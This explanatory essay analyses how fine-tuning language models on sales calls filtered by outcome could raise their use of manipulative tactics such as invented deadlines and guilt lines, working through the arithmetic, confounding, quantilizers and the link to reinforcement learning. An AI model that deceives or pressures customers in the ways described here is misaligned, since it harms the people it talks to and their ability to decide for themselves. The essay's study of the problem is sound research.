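# Does selecting human demonstrations by outcome teach models to manipulate?

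## What does it mean to train a model on successful human conversations?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. Many then train it further on records of people doing the job they want the model to do. Each record, such as a sales call or a support chat, is called a demonstration. Training a model to predict what the demonstrator said or did next is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. The usual method for language models is supervised fine-tuning, which *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (2025) treats as a special case of behaviour cloning.

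Outcome filtering means keeping only the demonstrations whose recorded result was good and training a model to imitate them. A firm that records its conversations often knows how each one ended, and it has an obvious reason to copy only the successful ones. The worry is that people got some of those good results by flattering, pressuring or deceiving the other party, and that a model trained on these conversations will learn to do the same.

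In a hypothetical example, a firm has recordings of 10,000 sales calls by its human staff, 2,000 of which ended in a sale. In 1,000 of the 10,000 calls, the seller told the customer "this price ends tonight", although the same price was available the next morning. The firm wants a model that can sell.

### From a recording to a training example

The firm transcribes each call and cuts it into pairs. In each pair, $x$ is everything both parties have said so far and $y$ is the seller's next turn, so a call with thirty seller turns yields thirty pairs. Training then minimises a quantity that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives in its standard form:

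$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability the model gives to what the seller said. Making the sum small means making the recorded replies probable. Suppose a customer says she would like to think it over, and the seller in the recording answers that the price ends tonight. If the model gives that answer a probability of 2%, the pair adds about 3.9 to the total; at 10% it adds about 2.3. Training therefore raises the probability. The formula has no term for whether the price really ended that night or whether the customer bought. If sellers used the line in one out of ten such moments, the best-fitting model also uses it one time in ten.

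Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that supervised fine-tuning teaches form. Sometimes form is all the developer wants. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a model meant to stand in for human inventory managers, including their imperfect judgement. It was trained on every recorded response, because dropping the poor ones would have made it less like the managers. A firm that wants sales has no such reason to keep failed conversations in its training data.

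### What counts as success

An outcome label records how a conversation turned out. In sales it may be a purchase, and in customer support a ticket marked as resolved. It can also be a customer's rating, a sentiment score (a program's estimate of how positive the customer's words were) or, for posts in a public forum, a count of upvotes. These labels differ in who supplies them and how hard they are to fake. Verified payment is among the most reliable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) has this label for 2,790 conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment, though the seller was a language model, not a person.

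Outcome labels can also be scarce. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations, only 17.4% of which had a labeled outcome. A filter that kept only conversations labeled successful would discard more than four fifths of the collection for lack of a label. Tannenbaum, who runs the company behind Javo, instead trained the model in two stages. It first learned to produce the seller's turn from the conversation so far. It then trained on pairs of seller turns from comparable moments, where the preferred turn came before progress (a stated intention to buy, a booking, a sales lead) and the other came before a stall or an exit. His description of the collection doesn't make clear whether the sellers were people, and his earlier papers on it concern conversations with AI systems.

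With a yes-or-no label the filter itself is trivial. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, set out the general recipe: choose a threshold, keep the examples that score above it, and fine-tune on those in the ordinary way. When the score can only be 0 or 1, this amounts to keeping the 1s. Applied to the sales firm, with $r_i = 1$ for every pair that comes from a call ending in a sale, the training objective becomes

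$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}} = -\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is the same as before, but summed over 2,000 calls instead of 10,000. In their experiments, Sodhi and colleagues filtered model-generated replies, scoring them by how close they were to what a human agent had said. Their results are therefore about the training method, not human salesmanship.

Every turn in a conversation gets the same label, based on the final result, and this matters a good deal for manipulation. If a seller explained the product well, answered two objections and then invented a deadline, and the customer bought, the model is trained to copy all of those turns with equal weight, along with any clumsy remark that nearly lost the sale.

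Developers already filter training conversations by outcome. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) describes training a small model on dialogue games using only episodes marked "success". The aim was only to show the model what a valid game looks like. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) filtered flight-booking conversations by task success and by whether the customer's requirements appeared in the text, which together removed 26% of the training set. Success in tasks like these is hard to achieve by manipulation because it requires a specific result, such as booking the right flight. In selling, however, success is itself a change in what somebody decides.

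Sales researchers have taken up the idea too. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) suggests that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on the successful dialogues in its collection might make it a better seller. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) extracted and summarised the strategies in successful past telesales dialogues. Instead of training a model on those dialogues, they stored the strategies as a library of scripts and had the system fetch a suitable one at each turn of a live conversation. Managers applied the same logic to human staff before any such model existed. The software company Cresta, in *Sales intelligence solutions to drive greater outcomes with AI*, offers to find the tactics that drive revenue in a client's past conversations and spread them to every agent.

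### Persuasion, flattery, pressure and deception

A tactic is any recognisable move in a conversation, and most tactics in a sales call are harmless. To identify the harmful ones, it helps to start with *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013), which distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion as ways of influencing behaviour.

Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves her to weigh them. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. A seller persuades a customer rationally when he tells her, correctly, that the new plan costs forty dollars a month less than her present one. Coercion forcibly restricts what a person can choose, which a salesperson on the telephone can rarely do.

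Much of selling lies somewhere in between. Flattery is praise meant to win goodwill, such as "you know this market better than most of my clients." Sycophancy, a related behavior in language models, means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Pressure makes refusing uncomfortable or tiring. Tannenbaum's rubric for auditing sales transcripts counts a further push after a clear no as pressure, such as a third offer after "no thanks, just browsing". Deception gives someone a false belief.

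These kinds overlap. The false deadline, for example, deceives people about the price and pressures them by making delay feel expensive. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen manipulation strategies for testing language models. It groups false urgency with sycophancy and emotional blackmail, and fabrication with tactics that distort information. False urgency could just as reasonably go in the second group.

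Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or applying pressure, rather than by giving them reasons they would accept. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) describes a standing complaint that such definitions don't explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. The alternatives are more unified but leave out some cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence includes a false deadline but excludes nagging, because people know when they are being nagged. Defining it as pressure short of coercion includes nagging but may exclude a quiet lie. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will capture every case. The broad definition is more useful for studying what a model learns from sales calls, because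 the calls may contain both trickery and pressure.

Even the broad version leaves hard cases, and two of them come up constantly in selling. One is sincere praise. Charm is first in the encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulative tactics, yet a seller who sincerely compliments a customer's garden tells her nothing false. Whether the compliment manipulates her seems to depend on whether it takes the place of a reason to buy. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen would count many such pleasantries as manipulation, but would deny that manipulation is typically bad.

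The other hard case is a true deadline. If the price really does rise at midnight, the customer has good reason to want to know, and mentioning it looks like rational persuasion. But suppose the seller sincerely repeats a deadline that her manager made up. Some of the views the encyclopedia surveys count this as manipulation because the belief is false, while others don't, because they require the influencer herself to regard the belief as faulty. Or suppose the firm does raise the price at midnight, but only to hurry people along. It has then changed the customer's situation without misinforming her, and the philosopher Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for interference with a person's beliefs and desires. The transcript reads the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the call.

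Many accounts of manipulation require intention, which makes them harder to apply to models. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) summarises Robert Noggle's account, on which the manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes. The encyclopedia considers an algorithm that tries out variations of an online platform and keeps whichever ones raise purchases. The algorithm might well settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could answer that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it manipulates in a looser sense. Akbulut and colleagues keep the word "deliberately" in their definition but measure how often a model produces manipulative cues. This is a workable way around the dispute, because a customer who reads a false deadline in a chat window comes away with a false belief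 whatever the model intended, and an auditor can count such messages.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A customer who signs up because of the false deadline and is then delighted with the product has suffered only process harm, because someone undermined her ability to decide for herself. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Labeling conversations by whether they led to a sale measures neither kind of harm.

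### Three links between the records and the model

For outcome filtering to teach the firm's model to invent deadlines, three separate things have to be true.

The filter can select a tactic only if it occurs in the records. If the firm's sellers never invent deadlines, there are no invented deadlines for it to select. The model may still have been exposed to the tactic in its general training, but the filter would not be the cause.

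The tactic also has to be more common among the successful calls than in the records as a whole. The false deadline appears in 1,000 of the 10,000 calls, or 10%. If it made no difference to sales, roughly 200 of the 2,000 successful calls would contain it. If 300 do, its share rises from 10% in the full records to 15% in the training data. If only 120 do, perhaps because customers resent the line, its share falls to 6% and the training data is less deceptive than the full records. Filtering raises the share of any tactic that correlates with sales, whether or not it causes them. For example, if sellers used the false deadline only when a customer was already about to buy, filtering would raise its share even though it caused no sales.

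Finally, the trained model has to use the tactic more than it would have without the filter. A model trained on all 10,000 calls would already learn to invent deadlines now and then, by imitating people who do. Measuring the filter's effect therefore requires comparing a model trained on the 2,000 sales with one trained on unfiltered calls, ideally the same number of them. Even if the tactic is more common in the filtered data, the model may not use it more, because other training can counteract it. Javo's training, for instance, included 34,000 examples that taught limits, such as offering no discount outside the site's policy.

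The links need different kinds of evidence. Only records of human conversations can show whether human sellers use a tactic and whether it correlates with success. An experiment in which models write sales pitches and an audience picks the winners can show how selection affects a model, but the tactics come from the models and may differ from those human sellers use.

### How it could happen without anyone asking for it

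In the example, a sales manager exports the calls marked as sold and an engineer runs a standard fine-tuning job on them. Neither writes an instruction to deceive anyone, and neither is likely to read 2,000 transcripts. The firm supplies only the labels used to select the calls. The sellers came up with the deadline, possibly by trial and error, and any preference for it comes from the customers who gave in to it.

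Because the filter selects only by outcome, it can also favour honest skill. If sellers who ask good questions close more deals, the filtered data will contain a higher share of good questions, which is what developers hope for when they collect such records. Tannenbaum hypothesises that general-purpose models lack exactly this material, real conversations in which buyers hesitate, object, compare, and then buy or leave. Which tactics the filter favours depends on what worked on the firm's customers, and the firm may not know which tactics those were.

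Someone may still be responsible. The philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which a person influences others without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what that person wants. A firm that selects calls by their result and never asks how the sellers got it comes close to this. On one of the answers in the encyclopedia, a system counts as manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

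## What changes when only the successful conversations are kept?

Filtering by outcome changes how common each tactic is in the training data, by an amount that can be calculated from the success rates. Suppose the sellers at the example firm use the false deadline more often than before, in 2,000 of their 10,000 calls. Of these, 600 (30%) end in a sale, compared with 1,600 (20%) of the 8,000 calls without it. The firm therefore keeps 2,200 calls, 600 of which contain the false deadline, so the tactic's share rises from 20% to 27.3%.

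### The arithmetic of the filter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the general result. Let $T$ mean that a call contains the tactic and $S$ that the call ended in success:

$$P(T \mid S) = P(T) \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S)}$$

A tactic's share of calls after filtering equals its share before filtering, times the success rate of calls that use it, divided by the success rate of all calls. For the false deadline, this is 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.22, or about 0.273.

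The rule is simpler in odds. The odds of a tactic are the number of calls with it for every call without it, so 2,000 against 8,000 gives odds of 0.25. Filtering multiplies the odds by the lift, which is the success rate with the tactic divided by the success rate without it:

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)}$$

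The false deadline has a lift of 30% / 20% = 1.5, so its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is again a share of 27.3%. A tactic with a lift of 1 keeps its share, and one with a lift below 1 ends up with a smaller share. Rare tactics stay fairly rare even when they work very well. For example, a tactic that appears in 1% of calls and triples the success rate ends up in 2.9% of the filtered data.

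A single round of filtering therefore has a mild effect. If the deadline line causes the extra sales, a model that used it in 27.3% of calls would sell in 22.7% of all its calls, compared with 22% for the human staff, and a model that used it every time would sell in 30%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a demonstrator picks by coin toss between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement available from always choosing the better option.

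Russo also proves an identity that explains why the effect is mild. At each choice, three numbers are equal: the relative gain in success from switching to the new behaviour there, the distance between the new behaviour and the old, measured by the chi-squared divergence, and the spread of success rates across the options, measured by dividing their standard deviation by their mean and squaring the result. For the false deadline, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the mean is 0.22, so all three are about 3.3%. Filtering changes behaviour a lot only where demonstrators made different choices and those choices went with large differences in results.

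### One turn at a time

A trained model produces one turn after another, each in response to the conversation so far, so the rule needs a version for single turns. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derived one from Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no outcome, Russo writes it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\pi_{+}(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x) \times \frac{Q(x, y)}{V(x)}$$

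As before, $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the seller's next turn. $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the human sellers say $y$ after $x$, and $\pi_{+}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model perfectly fitted to the successful calls produces $y$ after $x$. $V(x)$ is the probability that a call that has reached $x$ ends in a sale, averaged over everything the sellers might say next. $Q(x, y)$ is the same probability once the seller has said $y$, assuming that she then carries on as the firm's sellers usually do.

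Among all calls that reach $x$, a fraction $\pi_0 \times Q$ contain the turn $y$ and end in a sale, and a fraction $V$ end in a sale whatever the seller said. The share of $y$ among the successful calls is therefore $\pi_0 \times Q / V$. Suppose sellers answer with the false deadline 10% of the time when a customer says she would like to think it over. Of the calls where they do, 24% end in a sale, compared with 15% of all calls that reach this point. The model then learns to give that answer with probability 10% × 24/15, or 16%.

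*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule for any numerical outcome, not just success or failure. For example, if a model imitates only the calls that led to a $500 order, the new probability of each turn by the seller is its old probability multiplied by how many times likelier a $500 order becomes after that turn.

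All of this describes a perfect fit to unlimited data. A real model trained on 2,200 calls only approximates it.

### How far one filter can go

Because a tactic's success rate cannot exceed 100%, Bayes' rule implies that keeping only successful calls can increase the tactic's share of the data by a factor of at most 1 / $P(S)$. With 22% of calls ending in a sale, that limit is about 4.5. A tactic used in 200 calls, or 2% of the records, would make up 9.1% of the filtered data if all 200 ended in a sale.

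A similar limit holds for the data as a whole. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of the factor by which each item has become more likely. Each successful call's share of the data rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,200, a factor of about 4.5, so the divergence is log(1/0.22), or 1.51 in natural logarithms. This is the most the distribution of wordings can move, and it moves less if the same words can lead to a sale on one day and a refusal on another.

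The ceiling is lower when success is more common, and in some settings success is very common. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. Texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Keeping only the positively rated conversations among those rated could therefore raise the share of any habit by at most 15%. If a developer instead started with the entire archive and kept only the positively rated conversations, the share could rise to at most about four times its original level, but most of that possible increase comes from selecting the kind of person who answers surveys.

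The same ceiling appears in an AI safety proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015). A system that searches for the highest-scoring action may find a bizarre one that scores well but does damage nobody thought to measure. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to perform, and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth, or some other fraction $q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a version that ranks human demonstrations by score and imitates only the top fraction. If each call is labeled only as a success or a failure, and 22% succeed, outcome filtering is a quantilizer over whole calls with $q = 0.22$.

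A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as frequent as it was in the demonstrations, so the expected unmeasured harm also grows by at most a factor of $1/q$. For the sales firm, the average harm per call in the filtered data is at most 4.5 times the average in the full records. This limit is more reassuring when harm is rare in the full records. If 1% of all the human calls contain a serious lie, up to 4.5% of the filtered calls could contain one, compared with up to 91% if the initial share is 20%.

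In Carey's analysis, the guarantee also requires a limit on how much unmeasured good an action can do, and sales data may well violate that condition. Without the limit, a set of demonstrations can look acceptable on average because a few very good acts make up for some bad ones, and the filter can then remove the good acts and leave the bad. For example, an honest seller who tells a customer that the product won't suit her does her a service but loses the sale, so the call never reaches the training data.

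Carey tried the method on human play in three simulated tasks. Agents trained only to maximise a flawed score exploited the flaw in all three. Imitating only the top-scoring human play clearly beat imitating all of it in a task about controlling a hopping robot, but did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that satisfied the condition. The results suggest that errors in fitting the model can outweigh the theoretical benefit, though the human demonstrations were of game play, not conversation.

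Selection multiplies each tactic's share of the data by some factor, so a tactic that no demonstrator used stays at zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) treats this closeness to the original data as a drawback of training on successes alone, because it limits how much a model can improve before the developer has to collect fresh examples. For a firm worried about manipulation, it is a protection, at least for one round. If the firm repeats the cycle on the model's own conversations, each round multiplies the shares again.

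### Warm leads and cold leads

The formulas use only how often a tactic and a sale occur together, not whether one causes the other, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose sellers call 10,000 potential customers. Half are warm and buy 50% of the time, half are cold and buy 10% of the time, and nothing the seller says changes these rates. Sellers use the false deadline when they sense a sale coming, so it appears in 40% of the warm calls and 10% of the cold ones, which is 2,500 calls, or 25% of the total. The filter keeps 2,500 warm sales, of which 1,000 contain the deadline, and 500 cold sales, of which 50 do. The deadline therefore appears in 1,050 of the 3,000 kept calls, so its share rises from 25% to 35% even though it caused none of the sales.

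The opposite error is also possible. Suppose sellers think it undignified to use the deadline on keen customers, and use it on only 10% of warm leads, half of whom buy whether or not they hear it. They use it on 40% of cold leads, of whom 15% buy if they hear it and 10% buy if they don't. The deadline again appears in 25% of all calls. The 3,100 kept calls include 250 warm sales and 300 cold sales that contain the deadline, so its share falls to about 18%. The filter has made a manipulative tactic less common in the data even though the tactic increases sales, because sellers used it mostly on the customers least likely to buy.

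The customer's interest is what statisticians call a confounder, a background factor that influences both what the seller does and how the call ends. In a well-documented case from Crisis Text Line, counsellors' messages were more positive in the conversations that texters rated as helpful, so an outcome filter would have favoured positive messages. But texters with worse problems are harder to help, and counsellors have less reason to be positive when talking to them.

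Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the pattern came from the texters. They measured the habits of 4,861 counsellors in half of each counsellor's conversations and the outcomes in the other half. They then compared only counsellors working the same shift, because the service assigned texters at random within a shift. After these corrections, the apparent benefit of a positive tone largely disappeared, but counsellors who tended to write longer messages or echo the texter's wording still seemed to get better ratings. Because the comparison is between counsellors with different habits, it doesn't establish the effect of a single cheerful message. It does show that a correlation in real conversations can come mostly from differences between texters.

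### What the model can see

The effect of filtering depends largely on whether the model can distinguish warm leads from cold ones. If it can, the per-turn rule applies to each kind separately. In the case where the deadline makes no difference, 40% of warm sales and 10% of cold sales contain it, exactly as in the full records, so the model uses it as often as the sellers did with each kind of lead. In the case where the deadline works on cold leads, half of the 600 cold sales contain it, compared with 40% of all cold calls, so the model uses it more often than the sellers did.

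| | Deadline has no effect; sellers prefer it for warm leads | Deadline works on cold leads; sellers prefer it for them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the kept calls | 35% | 18% |
| Use by a model that can tell the leads apart | 25% | 30% |

Seeing the type of lead removes the false credit in one case and reveals the real effect in the other. This agrees with *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives the general result that behaviour cloning can match an expert's performance when there is no unobserved confounding, meaning that no hidden factor drives both the expert's choices and the outcome. Russo's proof that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate relies on a similar assumption, that the model sees the same situation the demonstrator saw.

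Sellers usually have information that isn't in the transcript. They can hear the customer's tone of voice, and they may have notes from earlier calls or a score for how promising the lead is. Some of this becomes clear from the transcript as the call goes on, because interested customers ask about delivery and uninterested ones give short answers. False credit is therefore probably worst in the opening turns, when the model has the least information. A firm could reduce the problem by adding the lead score to the model's input. But if its sellers' most manipulative lines really do work, the model would learn to aim them at the customers on whom they work best.

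A tactic's share of the filtered data can completely hide another consequence of what the model sees of the conversation. Suppose the firm with 2,200 sales in 10,000 calls has 1,000 calls in which the customer says no twice, and only 20 of those end in a sale. In 50 of the 1,000 calls, the seller tries guilt after the second refusal ("I could lose my job over this"), and 5 of those 50 customers give in.

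Keeping only the successful calls makes the model use the guilt line more often, even though the share of calls containing it falls from 0.5% of the records to 0.2% of the filtered data. The share falls because calls with the line end in a sale 10% of the time, compared with an average of 22%. But after a second refusal, $V$ is only 2%, while $Q$ for the guilt line is 10%. Sellers used the line 5% of the time at that point, but it appears in 5 of the 20 successful calls that reached a second refusal, so the fitted model uses it there 25% of the time. Customers will refuse as often as before, so over 10,000 new calls the model would use the line about 250 times, compared with about 50 for a model trained on all the records.

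This is five times the original rate, which is more than the supposed ceiling of 4.5. That ceiling applies only to the filtered data, where calls with two refusals fall from 10% of the total to under 1%, but the trained model has to deal with every customer who refuses. At any single point the rate can rise by a factor of up to 1 / $V(x)$, which is 50 after a second refusal. Russo explains more generally that filtering selects both the demonstrators' actions and their "lucky draws", and that a model that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The filtered data and the trained model's behavior match when the model writes a single answer without interruption, but they differ in conversation because the model doesn't control the other person's replies.

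An auditor who only compares how common a tactic is before and after filtering would miss this. It is better to compare matching moments, especially those where a sale looked unlikely. Twenty calls are very little to learn from, and a trained model would combine them with what it had learned elsewhere, so the 25% is more an indication of direction than a forecast.

### Luck

Some sales happen for reasons unrelated to the seller or the kind of customer. The customer's old machine broke that morning, or a rival's website was down. Over enough calls, such accidents happen at about the same rate with or without a given tactic, but a rare tactic may appear in too few calls for them to even out. A line that appears in 100 of the 10,000 calls and has no effect should turn up in about 22 of the 2,200 sales, but chance alone could easily make it 14 or 30. Its share would then go from 1% of all calls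 to between about 0.6% and 1.4% of sales. If a line with no effect appeared in 2,000 calls, its share would start at 20%, and the same amount of luck would leave it between roughly 18.5% and 21.5%.

The counselling records suggest how noisy human outcomes are. Zhang and colleagues used counsellors' ratings over their first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would later get the better ratings. The prediction was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If ratings from 40 conversations barely predict a counsellor's later ratings, one good rating is weak evidence that anything she wrote was worth copying.

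More data fixes the problem of that kind of luck, but it doesn't help when the success label ignores the size of the failures. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a small gambling game. One option always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses an average of 2.5 over all rounds, wins included. The records contain both options equally often. If a developer keeps only the rounds that paid 1, a third of them are winning gambles, so a model that imitates them gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 per round on average. Collecting more rounds wouldn't change this, because the losing gambles are never in the training set. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks where this kind of chance matters.

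A losing gamble in sales is a tactic that closes some deals but drives other customers away for good. Suppose that out of every 100 existing customers, the false deadline sells an upgrade to 30 and angers 10 into closing their accounts, while an honest pitch sells to 20 and loses nobody. A label of "sold" or "not sold" does not distinguish the ten closed accounts from ten polite refusals. The filter discards both and favours the deadline by a lift of 1.5, from 30 sales against 20.

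Past a certain point, stricter filters make the resulting behaviour worse. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably gave high rewards while the other 99 were erratic and gave much lower rewards on average. Raising the threshold for success helped at first, since only the reliable option met it regularly. Raising it further favoured the erratic options that occasionally gave very high rewards, and the resulting behaviour became worse than the original. A firm that trained only on its largest orders could make the same mistake.

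### Habits that come along

Good sellers say many things that don't contribute to their success. Suppose the 10,000 calls come from ten sellers with 1,000 calls each. One closes 40% of her calls and the other nine close 20% of theirs, which gives the usual 2,200 sales. Her calls make up 10% of the records and 18% of the filtered data. Habits that only she has become more common in the same proportion, including her well-judged questions, her remarks about the weather and her use of "to be honest with you". If she also invents deadlines, those become more common too, even if she would sell more without them.

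A model trained on the kept calls would at best behave like a staff in which she takes 18% of the calls instead of 10%. If her success comes entirely from how she talks, the model would sell 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than the average seller and far less often than she does. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute a related problem to pooling records from people with different aims. In their two-goal example, averaging everyone's behaviour before selecting by outcome left the final result about 13% worse than where it started.

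Other habits appear after a conversation has already started to go well. Zhang and colleagues note that counsellors say "you're welcome" after someone has thanked them. Grateful people are presumably more likely to leave a good rating, so the phrase would have a high lift. A model that reads the preceding message learns to say it in reply to thanks, which is harmless. But if an analyst ranked phrases by lift and told counsellors to use the top ones, they would end up saying "you're welcome" to people who had not thanked them.

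Outcome filtering only indirectly addresses the credit assignment problem of determining which of many turns led to a result. Every turn in a successful call gets equal weight in training, but not every turn becomes more likely. If there is no confounding, a remark about the weather that makes no difference to the outcome is as common in failed calls as in successful ones. For that remark, $Q$ equals $V$, so its probability does not change. The filter leaves padding and mild clumsiness as common as they were among the sellers, and increases only behavior that correlates with success.

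Developers can try to select more precisely by judging each turn separately. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, examine a method that imitates only actions whose estimated advantage, $Q$ minus $V$, is positive. They describe this as a counterfactual query because the advantage is how much better an action would have been than the usual one. Their tests used simulated robots, and even there many estimates were so close to zero that random error could determine whether the method kept an action. A single sentence in a thirty-turn sales call would probably be harder to score.

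Better credit assignment would also do nothing to protect the customer. When she says she wants to think it over, sellers answer with the false deadline 10% of the time. Those calls end in a sale 24% of the time, compared with 15% across all answers, so the other answers must average 14%. If each is close to that figure, a turn-by-turn advantage filter would discard them all for falling below the average, leaving the false deadline as the only answer to that statement in the training data. Filtering by whole calls raised its share to 16%.

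## How does this differ from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a reward, a number that scores how well an attempt turned out. Usually the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outcome filtering also moves the model towards whatever earns the reward, and for a firm that keeps only its sold calls, the reward is the sale. But the model only copies people and never talks to a customer during training. The two methods differ in how strongly they move the model towards the reward, and in whether they can find strategies that nobody in the records used.

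### The objective behind the filter

Let $\tau$ be a whole conversation and $R(\tau)$ its reward, 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's own conversations:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

With a yes-or-no reward, $J$ is the model's success rate. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that filtered imitation maximises a lower bound on $J$, a quantity that $J$ never falls below.

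The firm has its sellers' conversations, which occur with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$, and not the model's. The first step therefore rewrites $J$ as an average over the sellers' conversations, weighting each one by how much likelier the model is to produce it than the sellers were:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right]$$

This requires that the model never produces a conversation the sellers could not have had. The second step uses the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive number and is an equality only at $u = 1$. Applied to the ratio, it gives

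$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[R(\tau) \log p_\theta(\tau)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Failed calls have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing. The customers' turns don't depend on the model's parameters once the preceding conversation is fixed, so they only add to the constant. The remaining term is the log-probability of the sellers' turns in the successful calls, which is exactly what fine-tuning on those calls maximises.

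The bound touches the true success rate only where the model behaves like the sellers, and it loosens as the model moves away from them. Take the firm whose sellers use the false deadline in 20% of calls and sell 30% of the time with it and 20% without. Suppose the deadline is the only thing that varies and really causes the extra sales. A model that uses it in a share $p$ of calls then sells at a rate of $0.20 + 0.10p$, which keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. The lower bound is

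$$0.22 + 0.06 \log\frac{p}{0.20} + 0.16 \log\frac{1-p}{0.80}$$

This bound peaks at $p = 27.3\%$, the share that Bayes' rule gave for a single pass. Filtered imitation raises the bound to that maximum and stops there. At $p = 90\%$ the model would sell 29% of the time, but the bound is slightly below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the shortfall with a demonstrator who chooses at random between two levers, one that always pays and one that pays half the time. A model that copies only the successful pulls still chooses the worse lever a third of the time because, as in the earlier gambling game, the filter has discarded the failures. But developers have a reason to leave failures out. Le Roux and colleagues explain that training a model to make failed text less likely can ruin the model, whereas an objective without negative examples has an upper limit.

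Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to keep only the successes and weight each one by the ratio of the current model's probability of producing it to the demonstrator's, updating the ratio as training goes on. In the lever example, the model then learns to pull the better lever every time. The weighted records approximate the successes the current model would have had, so the method approximates repeated filtering without new conversations. At the sales firm, it would push the model towards using the false deadline on every call.

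Such weights need limits, because a model trained with them may learn from less and less of its data. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found this with a related scheme in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. After training on 10,000 medical questions, their model averaged 29.2% on medical tests, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the score to 42.0%. The same penalty would also limit how far a sales model could move towards using the deadline.

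### When the model supplies the attempts

*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as alternating between finding good data and imitating it. Outcome filtering does each step once, with data supplied by people. Rejection fine-tuning uses the same steps with text the model has written, and developers can repeat them as many times as they like.

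*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) analyses methods that sample several answers from a model, label each as good or bad, and fine-tune on the result. It shows that many popular versions optimise an increasing function of the probability of success. For the classic REINFORCE algorithm, the function is the probability itself. For rejection fine-tuning, it is close to the logarithm of the probability, and for GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, it is close to the arcsine of the square root. All three functions are highest when the model always succeeds.

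The basic REINFORCE update is an imitation step on the model's own successes. REINFORCE then samples new attempts from the updated model, whereas outcome filtering keeps training the model on the same human demonstrations.

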